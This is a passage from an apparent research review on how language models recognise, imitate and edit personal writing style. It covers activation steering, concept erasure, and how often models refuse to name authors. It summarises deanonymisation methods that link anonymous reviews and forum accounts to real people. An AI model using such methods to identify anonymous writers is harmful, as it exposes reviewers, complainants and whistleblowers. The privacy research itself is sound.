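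Every system did worse on fan fiction, although PAN supplied far more training text. A second DeBERTa system fell from 0.827 to 0.489 on the hard set, barely above a simple baseline's 0.442. Sung and colleagues suspect that systems did well on Reddit partly by learning which transition words tend to appear where one user's text ends and another's begins. The fan fiction scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best version of each system using the same documents they scored it on.

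A general chat model can also do this task. *Better Call Claude* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored 0.818 on the medium Reddit set and 0.661 on the hard one, according to Sung and colleagues. The medium score nearly matches those of the specialised systems, but the hard score is well below theirs.

Intrinsic plagiarism detection programs don't have to name anyone, but they do have to decide whether two sentences have the same author. They would perform much worse if a developer removed the ability to compare authors.

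### Editing for consistency

An editor who wants an essay to sound like one person also needs to find where the style changes, and PAN lists support for writers among the uses of its task. The Mistral results suggest that this skill overlaps with comparing authors. Sung and colleagues trained the model to place texts by the same author close together, using reviews, emails, social media posts and stories. This raised the model's score on the medium fan fiction from 0.613 to 0.682, even though the training did not involve finding changes within a document.

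Learning to compare authors across documents improved the detection of changes within a single document, which is some evidence that the two abilities are entangled. This result doesn't show that removing the first would damage the second. The DeBERTa system had no separate training in matching authors, but after learning from PAN's labelled examples it did better than Mistral on the hard Reddit set.

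PAN's tests can't fully settle whether editing depends on recognising authors, because they count a boundary as a change only if the author changes, while an editor cares about changes in style. If a writer moves from a chatty anecdote to a stiff paragraph of statistics, the editor may want to smooth the transition, but the tests would count detecting it as a mistake. If two colleagues write almost identically, the tests require a program to find the boundary between their passages, though the editor has nothing to fix there.

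Consistency editing may therefore need a less precise sense of style than PAN's task does. In the earlier example of the essay that two people revised, a program could find the shift by counting words per sentence. One PAN team built its system around patterns of punctuation and scored 0.752 on the hard set, though its models could probably also use other features of the sentences.

Performance also depends on the kind of document. Sung and colleagues built further test documents from five genres, and both systems did worst on instructions, where DeBERTa scored 0.609 and Mistral 0.686. Instructions follow a standard format and use set terms, which leaves little room for individual style. Errors there may matter little to an editor, since readers are also less likely to notice a change.

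Real collaborations may be harder than any of these tests. Co-authors usually try to make their sections fit together, whereas the test documents join sentences by people who were not writing together.

### Keeping a writer's voice while correcting it

A model that corrects someone's prose has to distinguish errors from habits. A blogger might write "Went to the shop. Closed, obviously." Both sentences are incomplete by the rules of school grammar, but a good editor would probably leave them alone. The model has to notice that the blogger regularly drops subjects, but it doesn't need to know who the blogger is.

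Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured how much of a writer's style survives an AI edit. They trained programs to attribute messages to a fixed list of authors, had a model rewrite other messages by the same people, and tested the programs again. Their measure, the Idiolect Erasure Rate, is the fall in accuracy:

IER = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the rewritten versions

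An idiolect is one person's characteristic way of using language. If a program correctly attributes 80 of 100 original messages but only 30 after rewriting, its accuracy falls by 50 percentage points.

The researchers used LUAR, the text-comparison program from the imitation studies, and a simpler program that counted short sequences of letters and words. The table shows how often each identified the right author before and after the model rewrote the messages for clarity and professionalism.

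| Kind of text | Authors | LUAR, originals (%) | LUAR, rewritten (%) | Simpler program, originals (%) | Simpler program, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 81.5 | 15.0 | 81.0 | 42.5 |
| Work emails | 20 | 71.3 | 18.8 | 93.8 | 65.1 |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 91.0 | 81.0 |

LUAR lost 66.5 points on blogs and 52.5 on emails, but only 1 on news, which could be chance. Each journalist covered a regular subject, so LUAR could still identify them by topic. A test that used only function words became much less accurate, which shows that the journalists' style did change.

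Using more text from each writer did not fully restore the accuracy lost when messages were rewritten. Malik and Awan tested this with 20 bloggers, combining several messages by each person before attributing them. LUAR identified everyone from eight original messages, but its accuracy levelled off at about 50% with rewritten ones.

Telling the model to preserve the author's voice helped the simpler program somewhat, but LUAR still lost most of the signal. This result is less decisive because the main rewriting model, from the Qwen2.5 family, had only 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers also tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, which erased almost as much on blogs (58.5 and 60.5 points) and about the same on emails. They report these figures only for the prompt that asked for a professional rewrite.

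*Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, revise 300 personal stories. Prompting them to preserve the voice made their changes smaller, but they mostly went in the same direction as without that prompt. The prompt was better at stopping the models from adding flourishes than from removing contractions, function words and first-person language.

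The best way to keep a writer's voice may be to change less. When Malik and Awan used a conventional grammar-correction tool, which fixes errors without rewriting whole sentences, LUAR's score fell by only 15 points. The tool preserved most of a writer's style without needing to recognise it. A model without fine style recognition could probably correct spelling just as safely, but it would have more trouble writing a new sentence that matched the writer's existing ones.

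LUAR's accuracy also doesn't directly measure how a text sounds to people. A friend might still recognise the blogger in a version that LUAR attributes to someone else, and the researchers did not test human readers.

These results make it hard to measure the harm done by removing a model's ability to recognise authors. Suppose LUAR attributes 20% of a model's edited texts to the right author before the removal and 18% afterwards. The removal would appear to do almost no harm, but only because the model was already losing most of each writer's voice. A fair test would need a model that preserves voices well before the removal.

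### What each removal would cost

In the table, E marks an answer that an experiment supports at least indirectly, and R marks one based on reasoning alone. None of the experiments here removed an ability from a model, so most answers about losses are R. The last four columns correspond to the four claims about losses in the first section.

| Task | What the model must detect | Needs a name? | Loss without naming | Loss without the name–style link | Loss without author comparison | Loss without fine style recognition |
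|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing tone | Features of one text | No (E) | None (R) | None (R) | None (R) | Personal quirks, but not broad tone (R) |
| Imitating a user from samples | Habits in the samples | No (E) | None (R) | None for unknown writers, perhaps some for famous ones (R) | Little if only the answers go, most of the task if the token probabilities change too (E) | Most of the resemblance (R) |
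| Imitating a known writer by name | Which learned style the name refers to | Yes (R) | Perhaps none (R) | The whole task (R) | Little (R) | Everything except genre and period (R) |
| Editing for consistency | Where the style changes | No (E) | None (R) | Probably none (R) | Some accuracy on subtle changes (E) | Subtle changes, but not obvious ones (R) |
| Correcting while keeping the voice | Which oddities are habits | No (E) | None (R) | Probably none (R) | The ability to check an edit against the original voice (R) | Little for light corrections (E), more for rewriting (R) |
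| Matching a text against sources | Shared content or wording | No (E) | None (R) | None (R) | None (R) | None (E) |
| Intrinsic plagiarism detection | Where the author changes | No (E) | None (R) | Probably none (R) | Most of the task (R) | Most of the task (R) |

The link column has "probably none" for three tasks because knowing the author's name might still help when the writer is famous. If a model recognises a columnist's essay, it may use what it learned about her in training to decide whether an odd phrase is deliberate. Nobody has measured how much this helps.

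### When a shared voice leads to a name

An editor may ask whether a new chapter sounds like the rest of a book. Answering requires the same kind of comparison as matching an anonymous complaint to staff emails, where the employer can find the name on the matching email.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, tested this kind of comparison on a much larger collection of anonymous reviews published by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Given one review, their system used Gemini 2.0 Flash to search tens of thousands of candidates for others by the same person. Nine reviewers tried it on 25 of their own reviews and reported which results they had written.

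The system placed another review by the same person among its top five results in 7 of 25 cases (28%) and among its top 20 in 11 (44%). Random guessing would succeed in 0.03% and 0.13% of cases. With so few cases, the true rate for the top five could plausibly be between about 14% and 48%, even before accounting for several cases coming from the same person.

The system did better on two older collections. It placed another text by the same person in the top 20 for 94% of searches among posts by 1,500 bloggers, and for 88% among emails by 174 people. Names in the messages may explain some of the email successes. Malik and Awan used the same source of emails, and when they removed sign-off names and quoted text, LUAR's accuracy on the originals fell from 71% to 58%.

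Zhang and Zhang told the model to compare writing style, but they did not test the effect of style separately from topic. Reviewers tend to receive papers on the same few subjects, so the model could have matched many reviews by topic. The study shows that a model can link anonymous texts, but not how much it relies on style to do so.

Linking two anonymous reviews to each other doesn't reveal who wrote them, but linking a review to a paper the reviewer submitted can. *ECHO* (2026) describes a system that does this. A language model scores each candidate paper on whether it fits the reviewer's expertise and whether the authors' replies to their own reviewers resemble the review in style. Once the paper appears with its authors' names, the link narrows the possible reviewers to those authors, even though the model never received a name.

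Identifying an author is easier with a short list of candidates. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) considers a reviewer who has a few guesses about who wrote an anonymous paper. Even when all the candidates work in the same field, models can use signs of authorship that human reviewers can't reliably detect.

Finding a change of style within one document and comparing the styles of two documents may differ only in how the user presents the text. If a model can judge whether the style changes between the fourth and fifth paragraphs of an essay, it has the information to make the same judgement when those paragraphs come from different people's files. A developer could make the model refuse to compare documents and still let it find changes of style within one, but removing the underlying ability would probably affect both tasks.

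The two uses do require different levels of precision. In the earlier worked example, a lead of 5 nats was more than enough to tell two co-authors apart, but of little use among 10,000 candidates. In principle, a developer could weaken a model's sense of style so that it could still help the editor but could not pick out an author from a whole conference. That would not protect someone who complained anonymously in an office of 20, where the same lead would make the true author about 89% likely.

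### Identifying people by what they write about

Some methods of identifying people barely use style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could match people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They ran the test on 987 people who had publicly linked the two, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The system could propose a match or decline to guess.

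With 1,000 candidate accounts, the system correctly matched 68% of the people (its recall), and 90% of the matches it proposed were right (its precision). With about 89,000 candidates, recall fell only to 55%. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, achieved 0.1% recall at the same precision.

These people were probably easier to find than most. They had been willing to link their accounts, so they may have revealed more about themselves than someone who wanted to stay anonymous. Everyone the system looked for also had an account among the candidates.

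Lermen and colleagues contrast their approach with the analysis of writing style and say it relies mainly on the content of what people write. A LinkedIn profile contains little ordinary prose, so style could hardly have contributed much. In another experiment, which relied even more clearly on content, they matched Reddit users across film forums using only the films each person had discussed and their opinions of them. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

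Removing fine style recognition would therefore make a model worse at imitating and editing people's prose while doing little to stop this kind of identification. The system summarises what someone has written, searches for similar profiles and ranks the results. Each step looks harmless on its own, and people use language models for all of them every day, so the system doesn't depend on any ability that a developer would obviously want to remove.

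## Are style, content and author identity stored separately inside a model?

A model's scores can't show whether recognising an author and using a style rely on the same knowledge, but its activations can provide better evidence. These are the long lists of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer. If author identity were stored in its own part of those lists, a developer could remove it without affecting anything else. So far, style and content seem to overlap unless training separates them, and there is much less evidence about author identity.

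### Four ways to look for an attribute

A direction here is a fixed pattern of changes to the activations, such as raising the first activation by 2 and lowering the fifth by 1.

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to predict an attribute, such as the author, from a model's activations | The activations contain information about the attribute | Whether the model uses that information |
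| Author embedding | Train a program to turn texts into vectors (lists of numbers) so that texts by one author lie close together | Something in the texts identifies their authors | Whether it is style or topic, and whether a chat model works the same way |
| Steering | Add a direction to the activations while the model writes | The direction can change the output | Whether the model normally uses it, and what else it changes |
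| Erasure | Remove a direction and measure how tasks suffer | The damaged tasks relied on something in that direction | Whether the attribute survives in another form |

The usual probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. It can detect an attribute just because the activations record which tokens the text contains, even if no later part of the model uses that attribute. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, warns that probes can often find features with no causal role, and uses steering as a further test.

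A model can encode features of style and still make poor use of them when identifying authors. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, a survey by Wang (2026), describes an experiment in which Kulumba and colleagues trained models to find texts by the same author. The models had the same starting point, data and loss, and differed only in how they scored the similarity of two texts. Recall among the top 20 results was 0.121 when the model used one averaged vector per text, and 0.497 when it compared texts piece by piece. Yet probes could read word length, punctuation density and the frequency of function words equally well from every layer of every model, including one that had never been trained on authorship.

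### How models tell novelists and genres apart

Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, studied how models recognise authors and genres from single sentences of 20 to 50 words. They used 81 novels by 27 English-language writers and a separate collection of 30 novels in five genres, including horror and science fiction. They trained two models, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Google's Flan-T5 XL, to name the author or genre. Both models got the author right for more than half of the sentences and the genre for more than 70%. On novels held back from training, the models did about 6.5 times as well as chance for authors and 2.5 times for genres.

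Before this training, Llama-3 could name the author of 33% of the sentences in the author collection, and of 88% of those by Dickens. Flan-T5 XL could do so for only one sentence. Hicke and Mimno inferred that Llama-3 had memorised the books, because they thought it unlikely to have a stylistic profile of each author. Newer models have succeeded with unpublished writing, which makes that assumption less safe, though memorisation could still plausibly explain the results for famous Victorian novels.

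The untrained Flan-T5 XL picked the right genre from a list of five for 44% of the sentences, against 20% for guessing. A model can therefore recognise something about the kind of text even when it can barely name the author. This is limited evidence about style, because content can also reveal genre, as in a sentence about a spaceship.

To find out which clues mattered, Hicke and Mimno altered sentences from the held-back novels and tested the trained models again. Removing capital letters and punctuation made the models slightly worse at naming authors but barely affected genre, and sometimes helped. Replacing proper nouns with a placeholder reduced performance by about 9% for Llama-3 and 4% for Flan-T5 XL. Hiding common function words and shuffling the word order hurt performance most. Flan-T5 XL did worse on the shuffled sentences than a simple program that ignores word order.

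Function words were no more important than other words. When the researchers hid the same number of randomly chosen words instead of function words, performance fell even further, by about 8% for Llama-3 and 0.5% for Flan-T5 XL. This fits the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that content words provide a lot of evidence about authorship.

Hicke and Mimno then examined Flan-T5 XL in three ways. First, they used Shapley values, a measure from game theory, to estimate how much each word contributed to the model's answer. Rare words had large individual effects, and the effects of common words added up over many sentences, but this revealed little about style. Next, they measured attention, the weight the model gives each input token as it produces the author's name. Punctuation made up 16% of the tokens that most distinguished authors and 12% of those that most distinguished genres.

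The third measure covered how writers use words as well as which words they choose. For each author, the researchers averaged the vectors that the untrained model produced for every word in context. The trained model was more accurate on authors whose usage was further from the average (accuracy and similarity to the average had a correlation of −0.57) and on those whose usage was more consistent between the training and test sentences (0.66). The researchers found no such pattern for genres.

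These differences are somewhat encouraging for a developer who wants to remove fine style recognition but keep the broad kind. However, pronouns and word order helped the models recognise both authors and genres, so the two kinds of recognition share some clues. Altering the sentences showed which parts of the text the models needed, while the internal measures are only correlations. Hicke and Mimno did not change any activations, so their study can't show whether a model would keep one ability if it lost the other.

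### Do author embeddings capture style or topic?

Author embeddings allow a more direct test of whether style and content can be separated, because researchers control what the training rewards. LUAR, the text-comparison program from the imitation studies, is one example. If someone always writes about sailing, a vector that records that topic can group their texts as well as one that records their frequent use of semicolons.

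In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues tested how much LUAR relies on topic. They trained versions of it on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction with some of the words hidden, then tested them on text with no words hidden. In each test, each version received 16 pieces of writing by one person and had to find more by the same person in a large collection.

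Hiding every noun made little difference, and sometimes improved the results. Hiding main verbs, adjectives and adverbs as well removed nearly half of the training text, but performance fell only moderately. The version trained on fan fiction improved on all three collections when nouns were hidden, probably because it could no longer rely on the names of characters and places. Proper nouns made up 35% of the nouns in fan fiction, compared with about 20% in the other two collections.

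The researchers concluded that these embeddings substantially reflect style. Their masking experiment shows that LUAR can learn from style when it has little else to learn from, but it may still rely on content words when they are available. Many content words also reflect style, since one reviewer may write "great" where another writes "terrific".

The newer results in Wang's survey suggest that ordinary embeddings rely heavily on content. One test measures how often a text's vector is closer to that of a text in the same style than to that of a text with the same content. An embedding trained without any control on content scored 0.24, and one trained to tell apart people writing in the same conversation scored 0.42. Both scores are below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means the vector was usually closer to that of the text with the same content.

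A larger benchmark from 2026 found a trade-off between finding texts by the same author and being independent of content, and no embedding did well on both. LUAR was the best at finding texts by the same author, with a score of 77.6 out of 100, but it scored only 0.106 for independence from content. A content-controlled embedding scored 0.323 for independence but only 45.9 for finding authors. Subject matter is evidently part of what makes an author easy to find, which agrees with the tests of how chat models name people.

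The survey also describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues that shows how much a style classifier depends on its training data. They used parallel translations of the Bible, which express the same content in different wording. In one version of the training data, a passage's content perfectly predicted its style label. A classifier trained on this version scored 94.9% when the pattern held but only 55.3% when it no longer held, with chance at 50%. A classifier trained on data where content did not predict style scored 87.4% and 86.7% under the same two conditions.

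A model can learn to recognise style almost independently of content, but it uses content as a shortcut when content also helps identify the author. This is very often the case in ordinary text, because each person tends to keep writing about the same things. These experiments used specialised programs, however, and a chat model learns from a different task. They show that a model can separate style from content, but not that a chat model already does.

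### Steering a model towards someone's style

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, worked with a chat model's own activations. For each text by a user, they had GPT-3.5 respond to the same request in no particular style. They ran both versions through Llama-2, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and subtracted the activations for the neutral version from those for the real one. The average of these differences over all the user's texts is the style vector *s*. To write in the user's style, they added a multiple of it to the activations *h* at one layer:

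*h*′ = *h* + *αs*

The number *α* sets the strength of the added vector. Positive values moved the output towards the user's real texts and negative values moved it away, but very large ones disrupted the writing. Adding the vector worked best from about the middle layers onwards.

One user had written many headlines on child safety, often with a colon followed by "Tips for" or "What Parents Need to Know". Given an article about teenagers online, the steered model produced "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". The colon is a stylistic habit, but "Parents" could come from the user's subject. The researchers scored outputs by how much their wording overlapped with what the user actually wrote, so matching either the style or the subject could raise the score.

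The subtraction removes content only if the two versions contain the same content. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a similar subtraction and states that it removes shared meaning. That is reasonable for what the two texts have in common, but if a reviewer always complains about delivery and the neutral version never includes that complaint, it stays in the style vector.

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to tell each user's texts from the neutral versions. The probes scored above 0.85 at every layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and did better in later layers. But GPT-3.5 wrote every neutral text, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting AI writing. Showing that the activations record a personal style would require probes that can tell one user from another.

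### Whether the same direction detects and produces a style

The direction that detects an author's style can differ from the direction that produces it. If they were the same, removing recognition would remove part of the ability to write in that style. Suppose Ann's sentences are on average 2 words longer than Ben's, and she uses one more semicolon per paragraph. Sentence length varies a lot from text to text (a standard deviation of 4), while semicolon use is steady (0.5), so semicolons distinguish the two authors better. But if the activations represent these two quantities independently, the mean difference between the authors is (2, 1), and steering along it changes sentence length most.

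A probe should give more weight to the steadier clue. The best linear probe divides the difference in each clue by the square of that clue's standard deviation, which gives (0.125, 4), so it weights semicolons 32 times as heavily as sentence length. Steering along that direction would add semicolons and leave the sentences about as long as before. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly explains that the mean difference depends only on the centres of the two groups, while a probe uses all the examples to find the best separation.

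*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets up a general test for attributes such as truthfulness and sentiment, using a range of directions between the best separator and the mean difference. The closest evidence for personal style comes from Zhang and colleagues, who calculated the style vector in three ways, including as a probe direction. All three improved the output, so in their experiment a direction that detected a user's writing could also help produce it. The same doubt remains about whether that direction represented the user or human writing in general.

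### What steering does to content

It may also take more than one direction to represent a person's style. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had a model rewrite a sample of someone's writing so that one aspect, such as tone or syntax, was the opposite of the original. They then calculated a direction for each aspect. The directions all shared a component, which the researchers call an "authorship backbone". After they removed it, 60% of the pairs of directions pointed in partly opposite ways.

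The backbone could be a sign that models represent an author's style as a unit, which would make it a natural thing to try removing. However, each direction comes from comparing a person's text with a model's rewrites, and the researchers acknowledge that the shared part may partly reflect the model that wrote them. The aspects were also hard to isolate in the text itself. Vocabulary changed most in 98.5% of the rewrites meant to change it, but structure changed most in only 25.5% of the rewrites meant to change structure.

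Steering a model towards a style can also damage the meaning of its text. Tran and colleagues had models rewrite Reddit comments in another person's style, then measured how well the style matched and the meaning survived. Stronger steering improved the style match up to a point, after which the meaning score fell sharply. A single-direction method scored 0.055 for style and 0.799 for meaning, while their combination of four aspects scored 0.485 and 0.694.

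How much meaning was lost depended on the model. On tweets, the same method gave two models almost equal scores for style (0.763 for Llama-3.2 and 0.756 for Qwen3), but Llama-3.2 scored 0.551 for meaning and Qwen3 scored 0.748. On Reddit comments, the meaning scores were 0.681 for Llama-3.2 and 0.821 for Qwen3. Some of the loss therefore comes from how a particular model responds to steering and isn't an unavoidable result of changing style. The scoring program may also count some changes of wording as changes of meaning.

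### Erasing an author direction

Erasure changes activations while the model runs, unlike unlearning, which changes its weights. A method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest change to the activations after which no linear classifier beats a constant guess. Suppose half the texts are by Ann and half by Ben. Let *μ* be the average activation, *δ* the difference between the two authors' averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how widely the activations spread in each direction. LEACE replaces each activation *h* with

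*h*′ = *h* − *δ* · [*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)] / (*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*)

The fraction is a linear probe's measure of how far the text leans towards Ann. The formula subtracts that fraction of the difference between the two authors' average activations, which makes the averages equal. A linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on the group's average activation, so no linear classifier can now achieve a lower loss than one that gives every text the same probability of being Ann's.

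To see how this affects other attributes, suppose each activation has two numbers and the first measures formality. A formal text lies at (5, 0) and a casual one at (−5, 0), a gap of 10. The difference between Ann and Ben points along (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine of the angle between the author and formality directions is 0.6. If the activations spread equally in every direction, LEACE subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the author direction.

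For the formal text, that part is 5 × 0.6 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) moves the text to (3.2, −2.4), and the same step moves the casual text to (−3.2, 2.4). The gap in the first number shrinks from 10 to 6.4, so later layers that still read formality from that number lose 36% of the signal. Retraining them to use both numbers could recover some of it, because the two texts are still 8 apart, which is a loss of 20%. With an overlap of *c*, the loss is *c*² for layers that read only the first number and 1 − √(1 − *c*²) for layers that use both.

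| Overlap between author and formality | Loss if later layers stay the same (%) | Loss if they learn to use both numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 69 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

The loss therefore grows with the overlap, from a little of the signal when the overlap is slight to most of it when the overlap is strong. But a real model's activations don't vary equally in all directions, and LEACE can use this to limit the loss. If authorship and formality account for nearly all the variation, and Ann and Ben write formally equally often, the formula turns (*x*, *y*) into roughly (*x* − 0.75*y*, 0). This removes the difference between Ann and Ben but leaves the formal text at (5, 0), so formality survives intact even though the two directions overlap.

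Erasing author identity again weakens information about style if one author is usually more formal. Suppose 80% of Ann's texts are formal and only 20% of Ben's, which makes the correlation between author and formality 0.6. LEACE then shrinks the average gap between formal and casual texts by 0.6², or 36%. It leaves the gap between Ann's formal and casual texts unchanged, and removes only the part of formality that helps distinguish her from Ben. An editor who wanted Ann's essay to sound consistent might therefore notice no loss, but someone who wanted Ben's paragraph to sound more like Ann would be worse off.

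The more authors LEACE has to erase, the more directions it may have to remove, up to *k* − 1 for *k* authors. For a thousand bloggers, that could be 999 of the 4,096 dimensions in the Llama-2 model that Zhang and colleagues steered. The number would be smaller if the bloggers varied in only a few ways, but those ways would probably include features that an editor needs.

Linear erasure can also leave the author identifiable. Suppose that after erasure, all of Ann's texts have a formality of 0, while half of Ben's are at 4 and half at −4. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. Yet a rule that attributed texts more than 2 away from 0 to Ben, and the rest to Ann, would always be right. Even a single cut-off at 2 would identify the right author 75% of the time, which is possible because LEACE's guarantee concerns a classifier's loss, not its accuracy.

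A language model could exploit such traces, because its layers also apply non-linear operations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that a model's activations encode only non-linearly, and steering with the mean difference fails for these. Adding a direction for a continent, which the model represents linearly, changed the probability of the intended answer by 0.77, while directions for concepts such as odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01. If part of a model's knowledge of authors is encoded in a similar way, removing directions would leave it in place.

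None of these studies erased author identity from a chat model and then measured its writing. A convincing test would remove the author directions, train a non-linear probe on the remaining activations, and ask the model to choose authors from a list. It would also have the model edit the same authors' drafts before and after the removal, and compare any decline with the effect of removing an equal number of unrelated directions.

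## What does refusing to name authors cost, and what does it leave in place?

A developer who fears that erasing author identity would damage a model's writing can leave the model's knowledge alone and train it not to name authors. The model still uses everything it has learned about style when an editor asks for an essay in one consistent voice, but it declines to answer when someone asks who wrote an essay.

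Refusing to name authors is the easiest way to suppress attribution. The developer doesn't have to find out where the model stores information about authors or list the people who need protection. One rule covers columnists, Reddit users and whistleblowers, including those the developer has never heard of. The developer can loosen it later if it blocks too much.

A developer can enforce a rule against naming authors in three ways. The developer can write it into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Refusal training can teach the model to decline, which changes its weights but only has to change how it responds to this kind of request. Or a classifier, a separate program, can check requests and block some of them. None of these methods is meant to delete what the model knows about authors, so it can keep the knowledge it uses for editing and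 imitation. It can also keep the knowledge it would use to name an author, so refusing isn't the same as losing the ability to recognise one.

### How often models decline

As of November 2026, models rarely refused to name an author. Of the models that Desai and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused most often, but on fewer than 2% of documents, including requests that the provider blocked. More often, these two models gave an explanation and concluded that the author was "anonymous", mostly because the evidence was insufficient. Counting both these replies and refusals, Fable 5.2 named no author for 6.9% of documents and Opus 5.5 for 6.0%.

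These figures come from the API. When the researchers ran Fable 5.2 on the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool for programmers, it gave no answer for 323 of them (26%), compared with 14 (1%) through the API.

To examine the difference, they took 500 Reddit comments and 500 public reviews and ran each text through both routes. They used the prompt from their main study and a shorter one that only asked who wrote the text. In Claude Code, they replaced the system prompt with their own, disabled the tools and removed the account's email address. Both samples had a larger share of writers familiar to the model than the full collections did, so the naming rates are higher than usual. The table gives the number of texts out of 500, leaving out a few blocked requests and other failures.

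| Texts | Prompt | Route | Right name | Wrong name | Declined | Said it could not identify the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Short | API | 157 | 139 | 77 | 126 |
| Reddit | Short | Claude Code | 22 | 12 | 443 | 23 |
| Reddit | Main study | API | 181 | 299 | 16 | 2 |
| Reddit | Main study | Claude Code | 145 | 146 | 199 | 9 |
| Reviews | Short | API | 128 | 166 | 22 | 168 |
| Reviews | Short | Claude Code | 47 | 17 | 205 | 218 |
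| Reviews | Main study | API | 134 | 308 | 14 | 28 |
| Reviews | Main study | Claude Code | 97 | 87 | 268 | 32 |

With the short prompt, Fable 5.2 named the right Reddit account for 157 comments through the API, but it named anyone for only 34 through Claude Code. So for at least 123 comments, the model gave the correct name through the API and no name through Claude Code. Chance is unlikely to explain most of this difference, because repeated runs through the API changed whether the answer was right for only about 12% of comments.

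The model evidently had the knowledge in both cases, so the suppression depends on how people reach the model. Something in what Claude Code sends, or in how Anthropic runs the model behind it, probably made Fable 5.2 more inclined to decline, but the study doesn't identify what. A separate classifier can't account for the refusals, because the model wrote them itself and Claude Code's classifier flagged none of these comments. Claude Code's usual system prompt doesn't explain them either, since the researchers had replaced it.

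Outsiders would have trouble finding out. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to its apps' prompts do not apply to the API. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompt for Claude Code. Even in the chat app, a reply he got from Claude Fable 5.1 described further blocks of instructions after the published part. A refusal rate measured in one product may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same model refuses in another.

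The refusals also did more to prevent false accusations than to protect anonymity, at least with the main study's prompt. Switching from the API to Claude Code eliminated 72% of the wrong names but only 28% of the right ones on reviews, and 51% and 20% on Reddit. With the short prompt on Reddit, the switch eliminated similar shares of wrong and right names (91% and 86%).

Fable 5.2's stated reasons fit this pattern. With the short prompt, 422 of its 443 refusals on Reddit cited the harm of naming the wrong person, and only 6 cited privacy. Its refusals on reviews mentioned anonymity more often, in 78 of 205 cases. A stated reason may not be the real one, but if the risk of error does drive these refusals, they will be weakest for the people the model recognises most confidently, who have the most to lose from being recognised.

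### The gap between knowing and saying

If a model declines to guess who wrote a text, an evaluator can't tell whether it could have named the author. *Truesight* describes this as a gap between what a model "knows" and what it "says", and suggests that post-training may widen the gap by teaching models that such guesses are rude.

A model may give no name because it cannot identify the author, because it has a guess but little confidence in it, or because it recognised the author and declined to answer. It may also judge that no person wrote the text. About half of the public-review replies that named no one stated that AI had written or helped to write the review, and the detector Pangram labelled 93% of those reviews as AI-written.

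Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 sort the replies into refusals and statements that the model couldn't identify the author. The sorting is useful, but the wording of a reply is weak evidence of ability. With the short prompt on Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the second kind of reply to 126 comments through the API and 23 through Claude Code. At least 103 comments therefore got that reply through the API and a different one through Claude Code, although the model had presumably learned the same things about their authors.

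Familiarity ratings are a better check. Through the API, when the model named no one, it mostly said that it could not identify the author. These replies were concentrated among less familiar writers, as one would expect if the model was telling the truth. Through Claude Code, the model often declined to name even familiar writers.

The results also depend on whether refusals are counted. When Fable 5.2 named an author on Reddit, it was right about 53% of the time through the API and 65% through Claude Code, so it looks better at attribution where it refused more. Across all 500 comments, it was right 31% of the time through the API and 4% through Claude Code. The second score is a fairer measure of how many people the model exposed, but neither score measures how many of the 443 authors it declined to name it could have named.

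The multiple-choice test that *Truesight* proposes could measure this. Suppose a model can recognise a share *k* of the authors and guesses at random among *m* options for the rest. Its expected accuracy is

*A* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

With four options and an accuracy of 70%, *k* is 0.6. If the same model named only 4% of these authors when asked without options, most of its knowledge would not show in those answers.

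Only part of that gap would come from reluctance. Picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it, as the experiments on reversed facts showed, so a model with no refusal training would have a gap too. A developer could separate the two causes by running both tests before and after refusal training. If the open-naming score fell sharply and the multiple-choice score stayed at 70%, the training hid the ability. If both scores fell to chance, the training may have removed it, though the model could instead have learned to answer the multiple-choice test badly.

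*Truesight* includes further checks, such as changing the order of the options and recruiting writers whose work has never been in training data. It deliberately covers neither open-ended questions about who wrote a text nor a model's willingness to reveal what it infers, because it treats these as separate measurements. A test of a refusal would need to include both, since the developer wants to know what the model will tell a user as well as what it could tell.

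### Which requests a refusal would block

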